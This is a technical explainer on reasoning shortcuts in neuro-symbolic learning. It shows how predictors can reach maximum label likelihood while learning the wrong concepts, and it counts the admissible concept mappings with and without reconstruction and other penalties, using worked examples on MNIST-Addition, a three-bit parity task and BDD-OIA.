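# Regularisation penalties against reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic learning: what they reduce and when they fail

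## What is a reasoning shortcut, and why does ordinary training not prevent it?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from raw data such as images, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. Many neuro-symbolic systems are classifiers whose predictions must respect rules written in advance, such as traffic regulations or the laws of arithmetic. In these classifiers, called neuro-symbolic predictors, a neural network converts the raw input into a few named properties, called concepts, and the rules then determine a label from the concepts. The design appeals to researchers in fields such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars because a person can read the concepts, follow the reasoning and reuse the concepts in a new task. These benefits depend on the concepts meaning what their names suggest.

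A reasoning shortcut occurs when a neuro-symbolic predictor learns the wrong concepts even though its predicted labels are right and comply with the rules. Researchers encountered such cases in some of the earliest work on these predictors, but Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) gave the first in-depth analysis of them in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. One family of remedies adds a penalty to the training objective, intended to make the wrong concepts score worse than the right ones.

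### The predictor and its training

A small driving task shows the parts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, simplify it from BDD-OIA, a benchmark of dashcam images. The input x is one such image. A neural network, the concept extractor, maps the image to a probability distribution over the values of the concepts. Two concepts matter here, pedestrian and red light, and each is either present or absent. The knowledge K is the set of logical rules that connect concepts to labels. In this task it is a single rule: the vehicle must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may go otherwise. A reasoning layer combines the extractor's output with K and computes a probability for each label y, stop or go:

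$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

Here c is one complete assignment of values to the concepts, such as "no pedestrian, red light", and p(c | x) is the probability that the extractor gives this assignment for the image x. The term p(y | c; K) is the probability of the label y given c. It is 1 if the rules lead from c to y, 0 if they exclude y, and in between only if they leave several labels open. The sum runs over all possible assignments, so the probability of a label is the total probability of the assignments that lead to it.

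Suppose the extractor gives red light a probability of 0.9 and pedestrian a probability of 0.2, and treats the two as independent. Three assignments lead to stop: red light only (probability 0.72), both (0.18), and pedestrian only (0.02). The predictor adds these and gives stop a probability of 0.92.

The training set D consists of pairs of an image and its correct label. Annotations of the concepts are expensive to collect, and D normally has none. The true concept values behind an image, its ground-truth concepts, thus stay hidden from the learner. Training adjusts the weights θ of the extractor by gradient descent so as to maximise the average log-likelihood of the labels:

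$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, D, K) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x; K)$$

The rules stay fixed during training. The highest possible log-likelihood is 0, and a predictor reaches it by giving probability 1 to the correct label of every training image.

The sum over c makes shortcuts possible. For an image with the label stop, the objective depends only on the total probability of the three assignments that lead to stop. If the extractor moves probability from "pedestrian only" to "red light only", neither the total nor the objective changes.

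### Pedestrians as red lights

Suppose an extractor never predicts a pedestrian and predicts a red light whenever the scene contains a red light or a pedestrian. The table shows the results in the four possible scenes, first under the rule for the car and then under the rule for an ambulance on an emergency call, which may pass red lights but must stop for pedestrians.

| Scene | Predicted concepts | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
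|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | go (correct) | go (correct) |
| Red light only | red light | stop (correct) | go (correct) |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop (correct) | go (wrong) |
| Red light and pedestrian | red light | stop (correct) | go (wrong) |

The system makes no mistakes in the car, whose rule treats pedestrians and red lights alike. Its concepts fail only when somebody reuses them under a rule that distinguishes the two, as in the ambulance, which then drives at a pedestrian. An extractor that labelled every pedestrian a red light and every red light a pedestrian would do equally well in the car. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules. For example, an "or" gives the same result whichever of its two sides is true.

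Shortcuts also undermine explanations and formal verification. If a passenger asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system will cite a red light that is not there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians relies on the concept "pedestrian", so if that concept is corrupted, the proof establishes nothing about people on the road. However, Marconato and colleagues point out in the 2026 overview that a shortcut is harmless if the user only wants accurate labels that comply with the rules, in the setting the predictor was trained for.

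### The definition

In their 2023 paper Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut by two conditions that hold together:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, D, K) = \max_{\theta' \in \Theta} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, D, K) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X)$$

Here Θ is the set of possible network weights, C is the predicted concepts, G is the ground-truth concepts, and p\*(G | X) is the true distribution of G given the input. The left condition requires the predictor to reach the maximum likelihood on the training labels, and the right condition requires its concept distribution to differ from the true one.

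The definition requires maximum likelihood in order to separate shortcuts from bad training. Better optimisation or more examples can in principle correct a predictor that has wrong concepts and a poor likelihood, but a shortcut already achieves the maximum likelihood, so there is nothing left to optimise. The rules and labels are not at fault either, because the analysis assumes that the knowledge is correct and that the data contain no violations of it.

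In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues use "shortcut predictor" for what the 2023 definition describes, and reserve "reasoning shortcut" for the underlying function that maps ground-truth concepts to predicted ones. The difference matters when some combinations of concepts never occur in training, since the function may then go wrong only on those combinations. When the training data cover every combination, the two usages describe the same failures. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) still uses the 2023 wording almost unchanged.

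### Why accuracy does not reveal it and more data may not remove it

Nobody can detect a shortcut from label predictions alone, because by definition the shortcut predictor has the same training loss as the correct one. The two may well also have the same test accuracy on new images of the same sort. The reliable check is to compare predicted concepts with annotated ones, but the usual training set has no concept annotations.

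The names of the concepts make the problem worse because people tend to trust them. In an ordinary logic program, a symbol means whatever the programmer uses it to mean. A programmer who wants to add two digits might define ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. But a network trained only on sums can use the first ten for the right digit and the others for the left, since the order of the digits doesn't change the sum.

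Whether more data help depends on what the new data contain. The 2026 overview describes a tiny version of MNIST-Addition, a task in which the predictor sees two images of handwritten digits and has to give their sum. The training set has two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. An extractor that reads each image separately can get both sums right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. A million more images of the same two pairs in other people's handwriting would not rule out this solution, but two new pairs would. If the training set also contains two 5s with the label 10, the extractor has to read 5 as 5, and therefore 4 as 4 in the first example. Adding a 5 and a 3 with the label 8 forces it to read 3 as 3, and therefore 2 as 2.

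In other tasks, even complete coverage does not rule out shortcuts. The driving shortcut survives when the training set contains all four scenes in the table. Marconato and colleagues (2023) give a starker case, in which the concepts are three bits and the label is their parity (whether the number of ones is odd). Each label is compatible with four of the eight bit patterns, so the labels cannot identify the pattern even after the learner has seen all eight. When they trained predictors on this task with the true bits as input and no restriction on the extractor's architecture, every near-optimal model had learned a shortcut.

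If two different concept distributions lead to the same label distribution under K, replacing one with the other wherever the correct extractor outputs it changes no label prediction. The altered extractor is therefore still optimal, no matter how many training examples there are. A theorem by Yang and colleagues (2024), which the overview restates, shows that if the extractor can represent any function and the labels do not determine the concepts, it can have zero expected loss on the labels and arbitrarily large expected loss on the concepts. This is possible because the extractor can give the true concepts a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

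Training may still find the intended concepts instead of a shortcut, since the intended concepts are also optimal. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in the overview that it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications, but they list many benchmarks on which standard training produced them.

### Three systems

Most experiments on the subject use three systems, which differ in how they bring the rules into training. The formula above describes one of them, DeepProbLog. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a programming language that extends probabilistic logic with "neural predicates", statements whose probability comes from a neural network. The sum over concept assignments can be exponentially long, so DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact structure that makes the sum practical to compute. It also applies the rules at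 test time, giving probability zero to any label that conflicts with them.

The semantic loss works through the training objective alone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, devised it as an extra term for ordinary neural classifiers. In the present setting a network outputs both concepts and labels, and the extra term is

$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c\,:\,(c,y)\ \text{satisfies}\ K} p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

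The penalty is zero when all the probability lies on concept assignments that satisfy the rules together with the correct label y, and it grows as more probability goes to assignments that violate them. Training minimises a standard classification loss plus this penalty multiplied by a positive weight μ. At test time the network predicts the label directly, without using the rules, so it can still violate them.

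Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and each logical connective becomes an arithmetic operation (*Logic Tensor Networks*, 2020). In the version that the experiments use, "A or B" has degree a + b − ab, where a and b are the degrees of A and B. With 0.9 for red light and 0.2 for pedestrian, this gives 0.92, the same as the probability calculated earlier. The two methods can disagree on more complicated rules. The training loss is 1 minus the average degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy K. At test time, the system takes the most probable concepts and chooses the label that best satisfies the rules.

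### Two senses of "penalty"

The semantic loss is a penalty, and researchers often describe Logic Tensor Networks as a penalty-based method too. Both penalise a network for breaking the rules, but a shortcut doesn't break them. Suppose an image of a pedestrian has the label "stop", and the extractor reports a red light with certainty. A red light and "stop" together satisfy the rule, so the sum inside the semantic loss is 1 and its negative logarithm is 0. The Logic Tensor Network computes a degree of satisfaction of 1 and a loss of 0, and DeepProbLog gives the correct label probability 1. A deterministic shortcut sends each combination of ground-truth concepts to exactly one predicted combination. Marconato and colleagues (2023) show that the same result holds in general for these shortcuts, as long as the rules fix a single label for every combination. Under that condition, all three systems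 have the same deterministic shortcuts. They can differ on shortcuts that spread probability over several combinations, because fuzzy and probabilistic logic treat uncertain concepts differently.

Increasing the weight μ on the semantic loss therefore does not help, because the loss is already zero. More elaborate ways of enforcing the rules have the same limitation. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes models that satisfy a rule trivially, such as satisfying "if A then B" by never predicting A, from models that satisfy it under an unintended reading of the concepts. Training that discourages trivial satisfaction can still leave the unintended reading in place. Marconato and colleagues raise this objection to a method by Li and colleagues (2023), which in their view ends up spreading probability over all the concepts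 that satisfy the knowledge, including unintended ones.

To exclude a shortcut, a penalty must measure something other than whether the concepts satisfy the rules. Such penalties are added to the likelihood term in the training objective and are meant to increase the loss for wrong concepts even when those concepts yield the right label. A reconstruction penalty measures how well a second network, the decoder, can rebuild the input from the extractor's output, and a contrastive penalty compares the outputs for different inputs. Entropy and smoothing penalties act on how the extractor distributes its probability. Other losses use a limited number of examples with annotated concepts, either directly or as prototypes to compare with new inputs. In the driving task, a reconstruction penalty may help because a decoder that receives only "red light" lacks the information to determine whether the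 picture should contain a lamp or a person.

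## How are the admissible concept mappings counted?

A penalty is useful to the extent that it removes wrong solutions, so it helps to know how many there are without it. Marconato and colleagues (2023) count the functions that map ground-truth concepts to predicted ones. They don't count networks because infinitely many settings of the weights can produce the same concepts.

### From extractors to mappings

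The count depends on two assumptions about the data. The first is that the ground-truth concepts g, together with stylistic factors such as handwriting, determine the input x through an invertible function, so the concepts can be recovered from the image. A pedestrian hidden behind a lorry would break this assumption. The second is that the rules give exactly one label for each combination of concepts. The function from concepts to labels is written β_K, and in MNIST-Addition it is the sum of the two digits. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues restate both assumptions in terms of probability distributions and judge that they hold for MNIST-Addition and BDD-OIA. The analysis also assumes that the predictor uses the right set of concepts and has unlimited data, so the shortcuts it counts are not caused by small samples.

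Many images share the same ground-truth concepts, since a 4 can be upright, slanted or smudged. Averaging the extractor's output over all images with the concepts g gives the concept mapping α:

$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(x \mid g)}\big[\,p_\theta(C \mid x)\,\big]$$

In general, α(g) is a probability distribution over predicted combinations c. If, for each g, the extractor predicts the same combination with certainty on every image of g, then α is an ordinary function that sends each g to one c. The intended mapping is the identity, which sends each g to itself.

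This step from images to concepts does not change which predictors are optimal. No probability can exceed 1, so the average probability of the right label over all images of g is 1 only if the probability is 1 for practically every image. A predictor therefore reaches the maximum likelihood exactly when its mapping leads to the right label with probability 1 for every g in the training data.

### The formula

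The support, written supp(G), is the set of ground-truth concept combinations that occur in the training data. Let A be the set of deterministic mappings that the extractor can represent. The theorem of Marconato and colleagues gives the number of deterministic mappings that reach the maximum likelihood:

$$N = \sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g) \Big\}$$

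The expression in braces is true when the predicted concepts α(g) lead to the same label as the true concepts g for every g in the support. A mapping adds 1 to the sum if it meets this condition and 0 if it fails for even one g. The identity always meets the condition, so N is at least 1 and the number of shortcuts is N − 1.

The formula has a simple closed form when the support contains every combination and the extractor can represent every mapping. Let n_y be the number of concept combinations with the label y. An admissible mapping can send each of these combinations to any of the n_y, so the label contributes a factor of n_y to the power n_y. The factor is 27 for three combinations and ten billion for ten.

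N depends on the knowledge, the support, the training objective and the set of learnable mappings. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues illustrate the effect of the knowledge with two rules for a pair of bits. Under the rule y = 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so only the identity fits. Under the rule "c₁ or c₂", three combinations share a label, so 3³ = 27 mappings fit (arithmetic). Each combination in the support adds a condition that a mapping must meet. The training objective defines which mappings fit, and a penalty can make that test stricter.

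The test applies to the mappings that the extractor can learn, and the extractor's architecture can reduce their number. If the label is the exclusive or of two bits (1 when the bits differ), an unrestricted extractor has 256 candidate mappings, of which 16 fit. If the extractor applies the same function to each bit separately, only two fit: the identity and the mapping that swaps 0 and 1.

### Two small tasks

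Task A is the tiny version of MNIST-Addition in which the training set contains only 3 + 2 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, and one digit classifier reads each image separately. The classifier can read 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, and the sum then fixes its reading of 2, so there are 6 ways to satisfy the first sum. It can read 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, which fixes its reading of 5, so there are 10 ways to satisfy the second. The two sums share no digits, so these choices are independent and 6 × 10 = 60 mappings fit the training set, of which 59 are shortcuts (arithmetic). This count covers only the four digits that occur in training. The other six can each be read as any digit, so including them would multiply the count by a million.

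In task A, an unrestricted extractor, which reads both images together, has no more freedom than the shared classifier, since no digit recurs. Adding the pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves the shared classifier only the identity. The unrestricted extractor can still map each of the four pairs separately, so 6 × 10 × 9 × 9 = 4,860 mappings fit (arithmetic).

In Task B, the parity task, the training set contains all eight combinations of the three bits, and the extractor is unrestricted. It can map each combination to any of the four combinations with the same parity, so 4⁸ = 65,536 of the 8⁸ (nearly 17 million) possible mappings fit the training labels. All but one of those 65,536 are shortcuts.

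Restricting the extractor leaves far fewer shortcuts on the same data. If a single function reads all three bits, the identity is the only admissible mapping. The combination 000 has even parity, so the function must map 0 to 0, and 001 has odd parity, so it must then map 1 to 1. If each bit has its own function, three shortcuts remain, because flipping any two of the three bits leaves the parity unchanged.

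### Adding a penalty to the objective

With a penalty P, training minimises the negative log-likelihood plus the penalty times a positive weight λ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; -\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, D, K) + \lambda\, P(\theta)$$

A mapping is admissible if it is optimal for this whole objective. Without a penalty, task A has 60 admissible mappings and task B has 65,536.

A penalty is guaranteed to keep the intended mapping in this set only if that mapping minimises both terms. The total is at least the minimum of the first term plus λ times the minimum of the second. If the intended mapping attains both minima, it reaches this bound, and any other mapping that reaches it must also attain both. The admissible mappings are then exactly those that fit all the labels and also minimise the penalty, so the penalty can remove only shortcuts. In this case, the value of λ does not affect which mappings are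 optimal, although it may affect how easily gradient descent finds them.

If the intended mapping does not minimise the penalty, the penalty conflicts with the label loss. For example, if the intended mapping has a label loss of 0 and a penalty of 0.4, and another extractor has a label loss of 0.1 and a penalty of 0, the other extractor has the lower total for any λ above 0.25, even though its label predictions are worse. The entropy penalty that Marconato and colleagues tested in 2023 can cause such a conflict. It reaches zero only when the extractor uses all the values of a concept equally often, and they warn that this may contradict the task when the data contain few of the values. In task A, for example, the correct readings use only four of the ten digits. Smoothing the concept predictions can also change the optima, as Marconato and colleagues note in the overview, and may make the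 maximum likelihood unattainable.

### Deterministic and non-deterministic shortcuts

The formula counts only deterministic shortcuts. A non-deterministic shortcut spreads the probability for one ground-truth combination over several predicted ones. This can happen because the extractor splits the probability within each image, or because it gives each image a single prediction that varies between images with the same ground-truth combination. For instance, it might classify red lights correctly at night but as pedestrians by day.

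Under probabilistic reasoning, which DeepProbLog and the semantic loss use, any mixture of deterministic optima is also an optimum. The probability of a label is a weighted sum of the concept probabilities, so if two mappings each give the right label a probability of 1, a mixture with weights w and 1 − w gives it w + (1 − w) = 1. Two deterministic optima therefore give infinitely many non-deterministic ones, one for each value of w between 0 and 1.

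Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse, that every optimum is a mixture of deterministic ones, under the two assumptions above. If the identity is the only deterministic optimum, there are therefore no non-deterministic shortcuts either. This guarantee depends on the rules fixing a single label for each combination. If the rules allow several labels, some non-deterministic optima may not be mixtures of deterministic ones, and a count of deterministic mappings cannot rule them out.

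DeepProbLog and the semantic loss normally predict each concept independently, so they cannot represent every mixture of mappings. For example, a driving scene with a red light and no pedestrian has the label "stop". The correct mapping predicts only a red light, while one shortcut predicts only a pedestrian. An equal mixture of the two would always predict exactly one of the two concepts, and so would always predict "stop". A network that gives each concept an independent probability of 0.5 also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, which leaves "stop" with 0.75 instead of the maximum of 1. However, the network can mix "red light only" with "both" by giving the red light a probability of 1 and the pedestrian a probability of 0.5. This mixture is a non-deterministic shortcut that predicts the label perfectly.

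The result about mixtures does not hold for fuzzy logic in general. For the equal mixture of "red light only" and "pedestrian only", a Logic Tensor Network computes 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the mixture is not optimal. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues add a condition called extremality, under which removing all the deterministic shortcuts is enough for other reasoning layers too. When the probability is split between two concept combinations that lead to different labels, extremality requires the reasoning layer to be less confident in its top label than it would be for whichever combination alone gives the higher confidence.

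### The published counts

The appendix to the 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives closed formulas for the number of admissible mappings under different training losses, assuming an unrestricted extractor and a complete support. In the table, n_y is again the number of combinations with the label y, and ν_y is the number of these with full concept annotations in the training set.

| Training objective | Extra condition on the mapping | Admissible mappings |
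|---|---|---|
| Labels only | none | product over y of n_y to the power n_y |
| Labels and reconstruction | different combinations stay different | product over y of n_y! |
| Labels and annotated concepts | annotated combinations go to themselves | product over y of n_y to the power (n_y − ν_y) |
| All three | both conditions | product over y of (n_y − ν_y)! |

The factorials arise because a reconstruction penalty prevents two combinations from sharing a prediction. The first combination can map to any of n_y predictions, the second to any of the remaining n_y − 1, and so on. The entropy penalty has no formula, and the paper treats it as a heuristic and studies it only by experiment.

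For individual data sets, the appendix gives the number of mappings that fit the labels when no penalty is applied. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of MNIST-Addition with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs in training, each made of two even or two odd digits. MNIST-AddMul has three training pairs, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3), labelled with their sum, product or both. The full BDD-OIA task has 21 concepts and four labels: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. All counts below include the identity.

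| Data set | Extractor | Published count | Value or correction (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | unrestricted | 4⁴ · 4⁴ | 65,536 |
| Parity of three bits | one function for all bits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Addition, all pairs | unrestricted | 1² · 2⁴ · 3⁶ · … · 9¹⁸ · 10¹⁰ | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ |
| MNIST-Addition, all pairs | one function for both digits | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | one function for both digits | 7 · 7 = 49 | 6 · 6 = 36 |
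| MNIST-AddMul, sums | one function for both digits | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-AddMul, products | one function for both digits | 2 · 4 = 8 | 20 with ten possible readings |
| MNIST-AddMul, both | one function for both digits | 1 | 1 |
| BDD-OIA | concepts predicted together | 7²¹ · 57¹¹⁴ · 280²⁸⁰ | about 10⁹⁰³ |

The even digits in MNIST-EvenOdd have six solutions, not the seven used in the count. They appear in the sums 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12, so the classifier's reading of 6 determines its readings of the other four. Only readings of 6 from 1 to 6 keep all five between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six solutions, which makes 36 mappings and 35 shortcuts. The figure for products in MNIST-AddMul is based on only four readings of the digit 2. The classifier in the experiments has ten outputs, and all ten readings are consistent with the product because 0 × 2 is 0 however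 it reads the 2. Both tasks still have shortcuts after these corrections.

The number for BDD-OIA is, if anything, too low for an unrestricted extractor. The calculation splits the concepts into three groups (moving forward or stopping, turning left, and turning right) and multiplies the counts for the groups, so it leaves out mappings that mix up concepts from different groups. These counts of optimal mappings also don't measure how likely gradient descent is to end at any particular one.

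### Counting by computer

The closed formulas do not cover disentangled extractors, which predict each concept from its own part of the input. Marconato and colleagues left a general method for them to future work. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides one in countrss, a tool in the paper's rsbench collection of tasks and data generators for studying shortcuts. The tool needs only a description of the task, so a user can run it before training a model.

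The tool represents a mapping as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each ground-truth concept value and a column for each predicted value. A 1 marks the value predicted for that row's true value. In task A, the table would have four rows, for the digits 2 to 5, and ten columns. Logical constraints require each row to contain exactly one 1, the predictions for 3 and 2 to add up to 5, and those for 4 and 5 to add up to 9. The tables that satisfy all the constraints correspond one to one to the mappings that fit the labels, and there are 60 of them.

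Counting the solutions of a logical formula is a standard problem called model counting, for which general-purpose solvers exist. An exact count can be infeasible for large tasks because the number of candidate mappings grows so quickly. An unrestricted extractor has 256 mappings for two bits, nearly 17 million for three and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for four (arithmetic). *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends countrss to models that learn the rules as well as the concepts. For its hardest cases, it uses ApproxMC, which estimates the number of solutions without finding them all, and restricts the digits to a smaller range.

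The counts in that paper assume a disentangled extractor, which processes the two digits separately. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* says the situation is similar without this assumption, except that the counts grow proportionally. The earlier figures for MNIST-Addition suggest that the assumption matters more than this. With all 100 pairs in the training set, a shared digit classifier has no shortcuts, while an extractor that reads both digits together has about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸. A network that processes the whole image at once can therefore have shortcuts even when the count for a disentangled extractor is zero.

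## Which mappings does a reconstruction penalty exclude?

In task B, 64,960 of the 65,536 mappings that fit the labels give the same prediction to at least two different bit patterns (arithmetic). Under these mappings, the prediction doesn't always determine which pattern the input contained. A reconstruction penalty raises their loss, because the decoder needs that information to rebuild the input. The idea comes from auto-encoders, networks that learn to compress an input and then restore it.

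### The decoder and its loss

Concepts alone are not enough to rebuild an image, since they leave out the handwriting. In their 2023 analysis, Marconato and colleagues therefore let the extractor output a set of style variables z alongside the concepts c. The style variables are supposed to hold such details, which have no effect on the label. Given the image, the network predicts c and z independently of each other. The decoder, with weights ψ, then gives the original image a probability based on both, and the penalty for an image x is

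$$\mathcal{R}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,z)\sim p_\theta(c\mid x)\,p_\theta(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\psi(x \mid c, z)\big]$$

The expectation averages over the concepts and style variables that the extractor assigns probability to, given x. The penalty is low if the decoder gives the original image a high probability for nearly all of them. Training adjusts the extractor and the decoder together, but the finished predictor does not need the decoder.

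The formula contains neither the rules nor any annotated concepts. The penalty therefore requires no annotation, but it also contains no information about what the concept names are supposed to mean.

### Keeping content and style apart

To work out which mappings minimise this penalty, Marconato and colleagues assume that both networks keep content separate from style. With s for the true stylistic factors behind an image, the assumption is

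$$p_\theta(c, z \mid g, s) = p_\theta(c \mid g)\,p_\theta(z \mid s) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\psi(g, s \mid c, z) = p_\psi(g \mid c)\,p_\psi(s \mid z)$$

The left equation requires the extractor's concepts to depend only on the ground-truth concepts, so a slanted 4 and an upright 4 get the same prediction. It also requires the extractor's style variables to depend only on the true style, so they do not indicate that the digit is a 4. The right equation requires the decoder to use only c to determine which concepts appear in the rebuilt image and only z to determine its style.

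Under this assumption, and with an image from which the ground-truth concepts are recoverable, the average penalty splits into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_\theta(c\mid g)}\big[\log p_\psi(g \mid c)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_\theta(z\mid s)}\big[\log p_\psi(s \mid z)\big]$$

The concept mapping affects only the first term. That term reaches its minimum of 0 when the decoder recovers g with certainty from every c that the extractor outputs for g. If the extractor outputs the same c for two different combinations, g and g′, the term cannot reach 0, because the decoder would have to give both a probability of 1 and its probabilities for a given c add up to 1.

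Proposition 6 of the 2023 paper follows from this argument. The number of deterministic mappings that minimise the penalty is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in A} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g,\,g' \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\,:\, g \neq g'} \alpha(g) \neq \alpha(g') \Big\}$$

A reconstruction penalty does not exclude a mapping if it sends different ground-truth combinations in the support to different predicted combinations. Two combinations that never occur in training may share a prediction, because the decoder never has to distinguish them.

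In the driving task, the extractor that reports every pedestrian as a red light fails this test because it gives three different scenes the same prediction. An extractor that swaps the two concepts passes, because the decoder is trained together with the extractor and learns to draw a person for "red light" and a lamp for "pedestrian". With this extractor, the ambulance from the earlier example would still drive at a lone pedestrian. Of the 27 mappings that fit the rule "pedestrian or red light", 3! = 6 pass the test, and five of them are shortcuts.

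The proposition excludes every collapse, but the penalty for a collapse depends on how often the affected combinations occur. Given only c, the best decoder assigns probabilities to the possible scenes according to their frequency. If two equally common scenes share a prediction, the decoder gives each a probability of one half, and the average penalty on those scenes is log 2, about 0.69. If one scene is 99 times as common as the other, the average penalty is only about 0.06. Separating the scenes during gradient descent then lowers the penalty very little, even when the rare scene is the one with a pedestrian.

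The argument also restricts shortcuts that spread their probability over several predictions. An equal mixture of the intended mapping and the mapping that swaps red light and pedestrian predicts every label correctly, if the extractor can represent it. But the scene with only a red light and the scene with only a pedestrian then have the same two possible predictions, so the decoder cannot tell them apart. When the support is complete, the penalty excludes every such mixture, because the n_y combinations with label y have only n_y predictions available and no two may share one, so each gets exactly one (arithmetic). In task B, infinitely many non-deterministic shortcuts fit the labels, and a perfect reconstruction penalty removes all of them.

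### How many shortcuts remain

The test in Proposition 6 does not use the labels, so the admissible mappings are those that pass it and also fit the labels. The intended mapping does both, so under the assumptions above the penalty removes only shortcuts.

In task B, an unrestricted extractor can map the eight bit patterns one-to-one in 8! = 40,320 ways. To fit the labels, a mapping must also send each pattern to one with the same parity. The four even patterns can be rearranged in 4! ways, and so can the four odd ones, which leaves 4! × 4! = 576 mappings. The penalty therefore excludes more than 99% of the 65,536 mappings that fit the labels, but all except one of the remaining 576 are shortcuts. One of these 575 shortcuts swaps 000 and 011 and leaves the other six patterns unchanged.

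Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in the workshop paper *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derived this count earlier for a simpler setting. In that setting, the input depends only on the concepts, so the model needs no style variables, and the training data cover every combination of concepts. They concluded that reconstruction is insufficient unless each label follows from only one combination. They also trained two small networks on task B, one to turn the true bits into predicted bits and one to turn these back. The model predicted the labels and rebuilt its input, but its concepts were still wrong. This confirms that gradient descent can end at one of the surviving shortcuts, though a single model is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

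Far more mappings survive the penalty in larger tasks. For MNIST-Addition with all 100 digit pairs and an unrestricted extractor, the count falls from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ (arithmetic). Replacing every exponential term in the published BDD-OIA calculation with a factorial reduces the count from about 10⁹⁰³ to about 3.5 × 10⁷²⁹ (arithmetic).

A reconstruction penalty can fail to exclude any shortcuts when the extractor is already restricted. If the extractor in task B uses a separate function for each bit, three shortcuts remain, and each flips two of the three bits. A decoder can reverse these flips, so the penalty excludes none of the three shortcuts.

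### One digit or the whole image

Which mappings a reconstruction penalty excludes depends largely on how much of the input the decoder rebuilds at once. In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues consider an extractor for task A that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4. Both sums (3 + 2 and 4 + 5) are still correct, but the extractor maps both 2 and 5 to the concept 4. They argue that reconstruction excludes this shortcut because the decoder would have to turn the concept 4 into two different digits.

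The argument holds for a decoder that rebuilds one digit image at a time and works the same way in both positions. All four digits then need different readings. The classifier can read 3 and 2 in six ways, each using two different values. For each of these, four of the ten ways to read 4 and 5 would reuse one of those values. For example, if it reads 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, it cannot read 4 as 1, 8, 4 or 5. This leaves 6 × 6 = 36 of the 60 mappings. One of these is the correct mapping, and the other 35 are shortcuts, including the earlier example, which reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

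A decoder that receives both concepts together and rebuilds the whole image excludes none of the 60 mappings. It receives (1, 4) for the first example and (5, 4) for the second, so it can learn that a 4 after a 1 stands for a handwritten 2, while a 4 after a 5 stands for a handwritten 5. No mapping that fits the labels can confuse the two examples, because one pair of predictions adds up to 5 and the other to 9. In general, a decoder for the whole input can exclude a mapping only if that mapping confuses combinations with the same label, because the label loss already separates the rest.

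The table compares the two designs on tasks whose counts without a penalty appeared earlier. The last two columns are calculated assuming perfect reconstruction and complete separation of content and style.

| Task | Extractor | Labels only | Decoder for the whole input | One decoder for single concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | one function for both digits | 60 | 60 | 36 |
| MNIST-AddMul, sums | one function for both digits | 2 | 2 | 1 |
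| MNIST-AddMul, products | one function for both digits | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Task B | one function per bit | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Task B | unrestricted | 65,536 | 576 | 1 |
| MNIST-Addition, all pairs | unrestricted | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | about 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ | 1 |

In the MNIST-AddMul task with sums, the only shortcut reads both 0 and 2 as 1. A decoder for single digits excludes this shortcut, so reconstruction can be enough when every shortcut reads different concepts as the same one.

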